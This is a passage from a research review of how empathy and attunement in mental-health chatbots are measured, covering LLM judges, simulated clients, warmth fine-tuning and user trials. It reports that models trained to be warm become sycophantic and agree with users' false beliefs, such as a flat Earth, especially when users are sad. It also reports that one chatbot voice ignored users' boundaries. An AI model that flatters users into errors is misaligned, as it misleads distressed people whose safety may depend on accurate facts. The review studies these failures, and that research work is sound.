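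The models tracked emotions less accurately for participants who had a mental health diagnosis. With partial credit, the average score was 0.310 for those without a diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one, and the gap appeared in all 11 models. This is worrying because people with a diagnosis are likely to be among the main users of a counselling chatbot. But the two groups had only six and five people, who each contributed from 2 to 50 conversations, so one participant who used the tags unusually could account for much of the difference.

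The gap also didn't extend to every task. The models were slightly better at recognising what the chatbot had done when the participant reported anxiety or depression (0.878 against 0.837). Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the standard list of emotions may be a poor fit for how some people express their feelings, which would mean that part of the problem lies in the labels.

All 11 participants were native English speakers in the United States, and the researchers told them the chatbot was not a therapy tool. Lubrano and colleagues state that the benchmark is "not designed to validate models for clinical mental-health applications" or to guide decisions about releasing models in safety-critical settings. A high score means a model predicts these participants' preferences well, but people can prefer a reply that is bad for them. For example, the user who stopped taking antidepressants might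 well have preferred the reply about shame.

### Experts' marks for separate qualities

Experts can judge qualities that users may miss. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of experts and LLM judges, and it covers seven such qualities. It used 1,000 requests for mental health support, each with one reply from a human source and nine from LLMs. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Each LLM judge produced 70,000 ratings, and the collection is called MentalAlign-70k.

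The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation for consistency, which ignores any constant amount by which a judge marks higher than the experts, and for absolute agreement, which counts that difference. The ranges below run from the worst judge to the best, and the last column is the judge's average mark minus the experts'.

| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge minus experts |
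|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

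The judges did best on guidance and informativeness, which concern practical advice. For empathy, they ranked the sources of replies in nearly the same order as the experts did, but every judge overrated empathy more than almost anything else. GPT-4o gave an average empathy mark of 4.8 to replies that the experts rated about 4.0.

Badawi and colleagues classify guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety as cognitive qualities and the other three as affective. They describe the judges as more reliable on the cognitive qualities, but this is true only of guidance and informativeness. Safety and relevance had the worst results in the table.

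The high consistency for empathy is also uncertain, because it is based on only nine averages per judge, one for each source of replies. The confidence intervals are wide, and GPT-4o's runs from 0.33 to 0.89. The human replies probably have a large influence on the result. The published averages imply that the experts gave them about 2.8 for empathy, while the LLMs' averages were all between 3.6 and 4.6. A judge that also put the human replies last by a wide margin would have high consistency even if it ranked the LLMs rather badly.

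### From averages to single replies

Judges can agree well with experts on average scores and still agree poorly on single replies. For empathy, the judges' mean squared errors in the study range from 1.12 to 1.39, and subtracting the square of each judge's leniency leaves 0.72 to 0.82. By this rough estimate, even after correcting for leniency, a judge's mark for one reply would typically differ from the experts' mark by almost 0.9 points, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst LLM.

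A simple calculation shows how the two results fit together. The experts' empathy averages for the nine LLMs have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Suppose the only other influence on a mark is random error, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for both expert and judge, which would put them about 0.85 points apart. Their marks for single replies would then have a correlation of

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.20.

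Averaging over 1,000 conversations divides the error variance (0.6²) by 1,000 and raises the correlation to more than 0.99. The judge would be excellent for ranking models but almost useless for telling a user whether a single reply was empathic. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's empathy ratings for single replies agreed only weakly with psychologists' ratings in the study of therapy videos.

Averages are a particularly bad guide to safety. The experts gave all nine LLMs between 4.5 and 5 for safety, leaving little difference between models for a judge to detect, and this alone lowers the intraclass correlation. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges may lack the expertise to assess safety, which is also plausible. The most important use of a judge is to find the few dangerous replies among thousands of acceptable ones. Comparing averages can't test that, and a clinic would need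 to know what share of dangerous replies the judge missed.

### Repeatable marks and correct marks

Newer models still give generous scores when they judge whole sessions. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which LLMs played both counsellor and client. Eight to ten experts graded each session. The models and experts used the same four scales adapted from the MITI, including empathy, and a fifth for overall quality.

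In six sessions, GPT-4 Turbo had only a minimal instruction to act as a counsellor. In another six, it followed a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question. In the remaining six, Claude 3 Opus used the same prompt. The table compares the two kinds of GPT-4 Turbo session, with marks from 1 to 5.

| Rater | Empathy, minimal prompt | Empathy, structured prompt | Overall quality, minimal prompt | Overall quality, structured prompt |
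|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.19 | 3.12 | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.47 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.75 | 3.86 | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.72 | 3.56 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.64 | 3.89 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

All four judges agreed with the experts that the structured sessions showed more empathy. On overall quality, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 clearly preferred the sessions the experts thought were worse, and Opus 4.8 hardly distinguished between the two kinds. These judges therefore found empathy easier to judge than overall quality, at least when the difference was large. With only six sessions of each kind, the comparison can't establish how well the judges would detect smaller differences.

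Calibrating a judge by subtracting its usual excess from its marks works only if the excess is constant. GPT-5.5's overall mark was about 2.2 points too high for the minimal sessions and 0.9 too high for the structured ones. Subtracting the same amount from both would still leave the two kinds of session in the wrong order.

Each judge graded every session three times, so the researchers could also measure repeatability. For empathy, the intraclass correlation for a single run was high, between 0.84 and 0.93. But GPT-5.5 gave all 12 structured sessions a 4 for empathy all three times, so its perfectly repeatable marks didn't show which of those sessions were more empathic. The experts' averages for the same two groups were 3.1 and 3.2.

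The judges' written explanations suggest one reason for their high scores. The explanations often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan. Experts who rated the same sessions criticised shallow reflections, too much direction and missed chances to explore the client's own reasons for change. LLM counsellors can easily produce politeness and structure, so a judge that rewards these qualities will tend to overrate LLM counsellors.

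The experts were also an imperfect standard. For empathy, partnership, overall quality and encouraging talk of change, the intraclass correlation was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert and 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel's average, which is good enough for a comparison. For handling the client's arguments against change, it was 0.03 for a single expert and 0.30 for the average, so disagreeing with the panel on that scale isn't strong evidence against a judge. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so there was little to grade on that scale. The experts rated the clients' naturalness at an average of 4.65 out of 10.

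### Choosing between two replies

Asking a judge which of two replies is better reduces the problem of generous marks, since equal leniency towards both replies cancels out. *HEART* (2026) compares replies by people and by LLMs to the same emotional support conversations. Human raters, who didn't know which replies came from LLMs, and a group of LLM judges chose between them. The LLM judges agreed with the human raters on about 80% of pairs, the same rate as between human raters. If each reply in a pair is equally likely to win, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.6.

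This is the most favourable result for LLM judges so far, but the human raters assessed other people's conversations. The figure also covers overall preferences, although the rubric included attunement and empathic responsiveness as separate dimensions. Two raters could prefer the same reply, one for its attunement and the other for its advice.

In the main AttuneBench test, which used all 200 conversations, no model picked the participant's preferred version more than 65% of the time. These pairs were probably harder to judge, because the chatbot had written two of the three versions and the participant could borrow ideas from both for the third. The three human readers agreed with one another on only 58% of the pairs. So in both studies, LLMs did about as well as people who hadn't been in the conversation. An LLM may be able to replace an outside rater with little loss, but neither is a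 good substitute for asking the user.

Agreement with experts also depends on the task the experts were grading. Wang and colleagues describe CounselBench, another benchmark, as a collection of expert judgments of single LLM replies to real clients' questions. Researchers can test an LLM judge by having it grade the same replies. But the benchmark's instructions, reproduced in *CARE-MH* (2026), tell the model to write one reply "assuming there will be no further interaction". A long and complete answer then makes sense, and a question to the client is nearly pointless. A judge that learned to agree with experts on this task could still misjudge a reply in the middle of a session.

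### An LLM in the client's place

Some benchmarks use an LLM instead of human raters to complete a questionnaire meant for clients. For CARE-Bench, Wang and colleagues built 500 client profiles from published Chinese counselling cases. Ten psychologists talked to the simulated clients and wrote rules to make them more realistic. One rule was that a distrustful client should first reject suggestions and only later reveal helplessness. Qwen2.5-Max then played the clients in sessions with six LLM counsellors, and GPT-4o completed the Working Alliance Inventory and the Barrett-Lennard empathy scale from the transcripts.

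DeepSeek-R1 had the highest alliance score, 3.96 out of 5, followed by GPT-4o with 3.62. To check GPT-4o's scoring, two psychologists rated 100 of the conversations with the same forms. Wang and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.72 between the psychologists and GPT-4o, but don't name the statistic. Overall, GPT-4o scored alliance about as generously as the psychologists, with an average of 3.58 against their 3.60, but it rated the emotional bond higher (3.87 against 3.69) and agreement on tasks lower (3.34 against 3.47).

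This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can rate a transcript somewhat as a psychologist would. Working alliance has an established observer's form, so an outsider can reasonably rate it. But neither GPT-4o nor the psychologists were the clients, and many of the items are about private experience. One item is that the counsellor "doesn't realize how sensitive I am" about some topics. If a client hides that sensitivity, the transcript may not show it, and an observer would then tend to rate the counsellor too highly. Even the oncologists in the breast cancer consultations, who had been in the room, rated empathy very differently from their patients.

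For now, it is safer to call GPT-4o's answers an LLM's rating of how the relationship looks in a transcript than a prediction of what a real client with that profile would say. Testing them as predictions would require real clients to have similar sessions and complete the form themselves.

The simulation also removes one of the clearest signs of a poor alliance, the client leaving. The simulated client had instructions to talk for at least 15 rounds and not to end the conversation too early. A real client who felt misunderstood in the third round might have closed the app, but the simulated one kept talking, which gave the counsellor more chances to recover.

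GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the counsellors, so it may have favoured its own style. There is no obvious sign of this, since it ranked fifth of six for empathy. Mistral Large also judged its own replies in AttuneBench, and ranked them eighth of 11. These rankings don't rule out favouritism, because an impartial judge might have ranked both models even lower. As a precaution, Badawi and colleagues left out each judge's marks for its own model's replies.

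### When the right reply is "I see"

Counsellors often use short responses such as "mm-hm", "I see" or "that sounds hard" to show clients that they are listening and to let them continue. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) reports how often these "minimal responses" occur in seven datasets. They made up about 21% of counsellors' turns in transcripts of English counselling videos and between 4% and 5% in Chinese and Japanese text counselling. They were almost absent from the four datasets written by LLMs. One of these, CACTUS, had three in 491,304 counsellor turns.

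Qi then selected almost 900 moments at which a human counsellor had given a minimal response, and asked LLMs to write the next reply. Some were told simply to respond as a counsellor, and others to favour a minimal response while the client was still describing feelings or experiences. Two smaller LLMs, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated each reply's quality and its risk of interrupting the client.

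| Language | Writer of the reply | Minimal responses | Judged quality (maximum 2.25) | Interruption risk (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | GPT-5.4, ordinary instruction | 0% | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| Chinese | GPT-5.4, told to favour brevity | 97% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | Human counsellors | 100% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | GPT-5.4, ordinary instruction | 0% | 2.12 | 2.81 |
| Japanese | GPT-5.4, told to favour brevity | 82% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
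| Japanese | Human counsellors | 100% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| English | Llama 3, ordinary instruction | 0% | 1.98 | 3.94 |
| English | Llama 3, told to favour brevity | 95% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| English | Human counsellors | 100% | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Unless told to be brief, GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response in Chinese or Japanese. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, compared with five for the human counsellors. It could write short replies on request, so it seems to have failed to recognise when they were appropriate. Training data may partly explain this, since a smaller model trained on Japanese sessions role-played by trained counsellors gave minimal responses 83% of the time without a special instruction.

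The long replies scored close to the maximum for quality, while the human counsellors scored between about 0.5 and 0.7. Across conditions, judged quality and interruption risk had a correlation of 0.89. Each data point is the average for one model or group of counsellors in one language, under one instruction, so the correlation doesn't show that one model's higher-scoring replies had a higher interruption risk than its other replies.

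These low marks are mainly a fault of the rubric, which came from earlier research on general response quality and didn't measure attunement. It gives up to two points for comprehensiveness, three each for professionalism and authenticity, and one for safety, then averages the four. The Chinese counsellors' short replies averaged 0.98 out of 1 for safety but only 0.10 out of 2 for comprehensiveness. "Mm-hm" is not comprehensive, so an LLM that gave it a low mark was following the instructions, and a human expert with the same rubric would probably have done much the same.

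The judges may also have introduced bias by grading all the replies to a given moment together, because a two-word reply can look worse beside a polished paragraph than it would alone. A researcher could easily test this by having the same judges grade each reply separately.

The interruption ratings have weaknesses too. They came from the same two LLMs, not from clients, so the correlation of 0.89 compares one set of LLM opinions with another. The LLMs could also see the client's next message when they rated the risk of interruption. Qi had searched for short replies after which the client kept talking, so that message usually showed that the client had more to say. Almost any long reply would then look like an interruption, but a chatbot can't see the next message when it decides how to respond.

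The human replies also do not prove that brevity was best, since no client or expert rated the alternatives. Qi warns that a chatbot that keeps answering "Hmm" could seem mechanical or irritating. People in a text chat may also expect replies longer than two words.

A rubric for attunement might score short replies more fairly, but this isn't guaranteed. EPITOME, the coding scheme for peer support, rates replies for expressed warmth, stated understanding and questions. "Mm-hm" contains none of these, so it would probably score 0 on all three, even if it was what the client needed to keep talking.

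## Experiments that make a chatbot warmer or more empathetic

To test what an empathetic tone does, an experimenter can take one model, change its tone, and try the old and new versions on the same questions or with randomly assigned users. Any reliable difference then comes from the change. Comparing finished chatbots can't isolate the effect of tone because they differ in so much else. Changing only the tone is difficult, and the main dispute in this research is over whether anyone has done it.

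### Training models to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warmth makes models less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. The instructions, given in the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, asked for the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance and validation but no change to the facts. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, ranging in size from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

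The original and warm versions of each model answered the same 1,625 questions on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The researchers also repeated the questions with added text, such as a sentence about feeling sad or a wrong answer that the user believed.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
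| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task, so seven extra points is a substantial loss, though smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. Sadness widened the gap, while anger and happiness made no reliable difference.

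Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, but the warm one is sycophantic. It offers sympathy and replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" In the same analysis, however, the warm models' error rate was still 6.8 points higher when users mentioned no belief or feeling, so only about four of the 11 points in the table come from sycophancy.

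These results concern general assistance, but they matter for counselling whenever a user's safety depends on a fact. The user who stopped taking antidepressants is sad and may believe that people who feel fine no longer need them. The warm models did worst when sadness was combined with a false belief. Still, the researchers added a sentence of emotion to quiz questions, and a model might behave differently in a long conversation about someone's life. They mention early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

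The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. The warm models kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. But the researchers acknowledge that cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth. Practice at giving short, direct answers might help with quiz questions and so offset any loss of accuracy from fine-tuning itself.

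### A control without the warm tone

Fine-tuning can make a model forget things whatever the tone of the examples. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore added the control that the earlier study lacked. They prepared three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection: one with the original replies, one with warm replies and one with a tone adapted to each request. They trained three small models, each with about eight billion parameters, on each version. The table shows the results for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

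| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling answers (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.32 |
| Factual recall | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| School mathematics | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Honesty under pressure | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The large gain in empathy does not appear to explain the fall in factual recall from 0.49 to 0.44, because control training on the original replies reduced recall further, to 0.35, without increasing empathy.

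The other two models show the same pattern on average. Both studies drew their trivia, misconception and medical questions from the same sources. Across those three tests and the three models, accuracy fell by an average of about six points with both the warm replies and the original ones. The loss with warm replies is close to the 7.4 points in the earlier study, but on these figures warmth accounts for none of it.

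Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training conversations, which ran over several turns, and the tests, which mostly asked single questions. Their control shows that warmth isn't necessarily the cause when a model gets worse after warm training, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless. In the other two models, from the Llama and Qwen families, factual recall was 0.04 lower after training on warm replies than after training on the original ones. The comparison may also understate the harm from warmth, because rewriting a reply can tidy or correct it, while the control's replies were left unchanged.

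The two controls still give conflicting results. Cold training did little damage in the earlier study, but training on the original replies did a lot in the later one. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, while the earlier researchers tried cold training only on larger ones. Settling the question would require training those larger models on the original 1,617 conversations without rewriting them.

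The new control also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Shi and colleagues tested whether models sided with users on matters of opinion, such as politics and philosophy. The three models already did so in 94% to 96% of cases before any training, so warm training could hardly have made them more agreeable. Nobody has yet repeated the test of false factual beliefs with a control that keeps the original replies.

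Neither study is mainly about attunement. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow "My friend said" or "The stranger said", and they confirmed the result with human raters. When Shi and colleagues used this program to choose the more empathetic of two replies, it matched people's choice only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint included "warm and empathetic", but the final version's title has only "warm".

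Warm training may have drawbacks, but neither study settles the question. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warm training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers. They propose adding examples in which the model stays warm towards disagreeable users.

### Warmth by instruction

A developer can also make a chatbot warmer by changing its standing instructions. This involves no training, so forgetting can't explain the result. Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B eight sets of instructions, seven of which appear in the table. GPT-4o rated the empathy of its answers to counselling questions, and the other two columns show the share of correct answers.

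| Instruction | Empathy (1 to 5) | Medical reasoning | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid emotional language | 3.47 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Be friendly | 3.75 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Be warm and supportive | 4.04 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Put emotional connection first | 4.69 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Talk like the user's closest friend | 4.67 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Be warm only on emotional topics | 3.64 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
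| Put accuracy first | 3.78 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The "closest friend" instructions, taken from Ibrahim and colleagues, halved the medical reasoning score. This is the clearest sign that blanket warmth can itself do damage. The instruction to put emotional connection first had almost the same empathy rating but did much less damage, so a developer could not have told from the rating alone which was worse.

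The effect depends on the model and the task. With the same "closest friend" instructions, GPT-4o-mini's medical reasoning score rose from 0.61 to 0.63, but its factual recall score fell from 0.73 to 0.62. Some of that fall may be due to the scoring, which required an exact match and so could mark a correct but chatty answer wrong. Llama's mathematics score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, perhaps because longer instructions helped a weak model organise its work.

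### Adapting the tone to the task

The third version of the training data was direct about facts, firm about mistaken claims, professional about medical, legal and safety matters, and warm about emotional ones. After training on it, all three models scored higher for honesty on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The Llama model's score rose from 0.50 to 0.70, whereas training it on warm replies instead lowered the score to 0.42.

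However, the adapted tone reduced empathy. All three models scored lower on counselling questions than before training, even though the tone was supposed to be warm there. GPT-4o-mini's empathy rating also fell, from 3.67 to 3.35, when its instructions were to be warm only on emotional topics, apparently because it applied a warning against unnecessary warmth too broadly.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and wrote both warm and adapted replies to the same questions. Most of the earlier losses shrank or disappeared. The main exception was honesty, where the adapted tone did better in every model.

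| Model | Honesty before training | Warm replies | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The questions were the same, so the gap between the last two columns comes from how the replies were written. This is decent evidence that applying warmth everywhere makes a model less likely to stick to its answers. But the smaller set had no neutral-tone version, so we can't tell how much of the loss from the first column is due to warmth. The examples also came from some of the same collections as the tests, which makes good results easier to get.

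Warm training did not appear to make emotional messages harder for the models from this second round to handle. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to the questions, factual recall fell by 0.05 in the warm Llama model and by 0.04 in the untrained one. In medical reasoning, the untrained Llama model fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering their medical question. The warm version fell by only 0.04. This conflicts with the finding that sadness is especially harmful to warm models, but the tests and training data were different.

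Another experiment used something close to an attunement score as the training reward. An LLM judge scored a small Qwen model on whether it understood the user's point of view, expressed that understanding well, and met a need the user hadn't stated. Training raised a separate empathy rating from 3.59 to 3.92, while factual recall fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and honesty from 0.26 to 0.20. Most other abilities hardly changed. Such losses are to be expected when the reward doesn't measure recall or honesty, but this was a single run on one model. It also had no comparison with a neutral reward, so Shi and colleagues' objection to earlier work applies here too.

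### People rate AI empathy higher but choose humans

None of these experiments involved a person in distress. In experiments with people, the simplest thing to measure is how a reply makes them feel. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, also let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply. In three studies, participants imagined an event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. After choosing, they read a reply that really came from that source and rated it on a seven-point scale. In the fourth study, the events came from the participants' own lives.

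| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in rated empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 (combined with feeling cared for) |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and other skilled writers | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Members of the public | 58% | 0.26 |

AI replies also made participants feel more heard in the last three studies. But the AI's lead was small when the human replies came from skilled writers, so much of its advantage in the first two studies may reflect the limits of student assistants. The preference for humans was also modest, with about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies choosing the AI most of the time.

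These ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment would usually provide, because participants chose whether an AI or a person would reply. Someone might choose the AI for problems where a stranger's sympathy matters less, and then be satisfied with its reply. Wenger and colleagues also tested single replies from strangers and did not follow participants afterwards. The AI's replies had no consistent advantage over good human replies in authenticity or in how connected participants felt to the writer.

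Perceived effort may explain part of the pattern. Participants thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, although writing a sympathetic paragraph takes it no effort. The more effort they saw in a reply, the more empathetic they found it, especially for human writers. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that frequent users of AI did not seem more willing to choose its empathy. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available.

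People also judge a reply differently when they know it comes from an AI. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* concludes that people rate AI-written language as more empathetic than human writing, but rate a text lower when they think an AI wrote it. In a study that Harvard describes, labelling a reply as AI-written mattered little when the reply showed understanding, and more when it claimed to share the person's feelings or to care. A chatbot may therefore be safer saying "That sounds exhausting" than "I feel your pain". This difference would not show up in ratings from people who don't know the source of a reply.

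### Four weeks with a more engaging chatbot

Counselling takes longer than one reply, and people's reactions to a chatbot can change over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT researchers in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The neutral voice was instructed to be professional, and the engaging voice to be more expressive in both sound and wording.

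The table gives regression coefficients for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4) and emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) at the end of the trial. Each coefficient compares one voice with text, holding starting levels and daily use constant.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per day | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Replies that a classifier counted as empathetic | 47% | 29% | 43% |
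| Loneliness, compared with text | | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, compared with text | | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The engaging voice produced the least dependence, even though far more of its replies were empathetic than the neutral voice's. This is not what we would expect if empathetic replies made people dependent. But the trial can't isolate the effect of empathy, because the conditions also differed in other ways. For example, the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text.

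Holding daily use constant is also a problem because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. If the extra time caused some of that harm, the coefficients in the table leave out that part of the voice's effect. The trial can't establish whether it did, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The apparent advantages of both voices over text faded with longer daily use.

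Users who believed the chatbot recognised and cared about their negative feelings socialised more with other people by the end of the study, while those who believed it was affected by their feelings and shared them were more dependent on it. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so they may be a result of how users were doing. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness could be due to the season.

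A larger trial controlled the tone more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

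| Users' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2 (not significant) |

Users felt better understood by the warmer versions but did not find them more helpful, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. The trial deliberately raised users' sense of being understood, which is close to what clients' ratings of empathy measure, but did not find the benefit that research on human therapists might lead a developer to expect.

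The result still can't be applied directly to counselling. The participants weren't seeking treatment, and half of them had to discuss politics. The warmer versions also joked, claimed to have had experiences and talked about themselves, which a counsellor would rarely do. The trial is better evidence about companionship and everyday use.

In the first conversation, the warmer versions scored 11 points higher on how engaging they were, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to four. A benchmark that collects ratings after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much people go on liking a very warm chatbot. Over the month, people felt less understood but sadder at parting. Appeal and attachment were both highest at a moderate level of warmth.

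### Empathy and distress

For counselling, the most useful experiment would randomly assign distressed people to an empathetic or a neutral version of the same chatbot and track their symptoms. The existing evidence on distress falls short of this. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that chatbots and similar programs reduced general distress by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was larger in trials where the program gave empathic responses (p = 0.03). But the trials randomly assigned people to a program or a comparison condition, not to an empathic or a non-empathic program. The empathic programs may also have been newer or better designed, and personalised programs had larger effects too.

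*Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* reports a randomised experiment that measured mood. After an experience of social exclusion, 64 participants talked to Rose, an animated chatbot, and another 64 filled in a questionnaire. Because the comparison was a questionnaire rather than a neutral chatbot, any difference in mood could come from company or distraction as well as from empathy. Participants also answered Rose mainly through multiple-choice menus, so the experiment is a poor guide to conversations with an LLM.

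*Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes in education* compared different kinds of caring tone more directly, in teaching about sustainable development. Users reported more distress after talking to a chatbot instructed to be empathic (1.90) than after talking to one instructed to be compassionate (1.40) or after the control condition (1.52). This fits Nook and Zaki's distinction between sharing an emotion and wanting someone to be better off. Some distress may be acceptable in a lesson about other people's hardship, but it would be a worse sign in users of a counselling chatbot.

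## Chatbots with real users: clinical ratings, trials and chat logs

In a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, people with depression who used it improved more than people on a waiting list, and users rated their working alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. But the trial can't show that attunement caused the improvement. In other studies, raters found a chatbot better at empathy than at adapting a treatment to the person, and psychologists found chatbot replies that sounded understanding but were harmful.

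### A chatbot graded like a human therapist

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, graded a chatbot on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which assessors use to judge how well human therapists deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Sixty-five university students each had one 30-minute session with the chatbot about a problem such as presentation anxiety, worrying or perfectionism. The researchers excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder.

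*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a chatbot guided by a second model, which monitored the conversation and the time in the background. The second model signalled when to move from building a connection to working out what kept the problem going, then to trying a technique, and finally to closing the session. The chatbot and student exchanged 49 messages on average.

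Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts. The scale has 11 items worth up to 6 points each, for a maximum of 66. Assessors generally treat 40 as the threshold for adequate competence, and the chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. Herbener told Dolan that the team was surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied between sessions.

For comparison, the researchers pooled 18 earlier studies that used the same scale with human therapists. The therapists averaged 40.3 points and the chatbot 38.1 after an adjustment. The gap depended heavily on which human studies the researchers used. In the table, a negative Cohen's d means the chatbot scored lower than the therapists.

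| Human studies compared with the chatbot | Number | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.30 | 0.020 |
| High methodological quality | 6 | −0.08 | 0.506 |
| Medium methodological quality | 5 | +0.52 | below 0.001 |

If all 17 studies were weighted equally, the six in neither of the lower rows would need an average d of about −1.2 to produce the overall figure. The therapists' lead therefore seems to come mostly from those six, which were presumably the weakest studies. This is a good reason not to conclude that the chatbot was worse than a typical therapist, but it doesn't establish that the two were equal, because the therapists in the earlier studies had different clients and raters.

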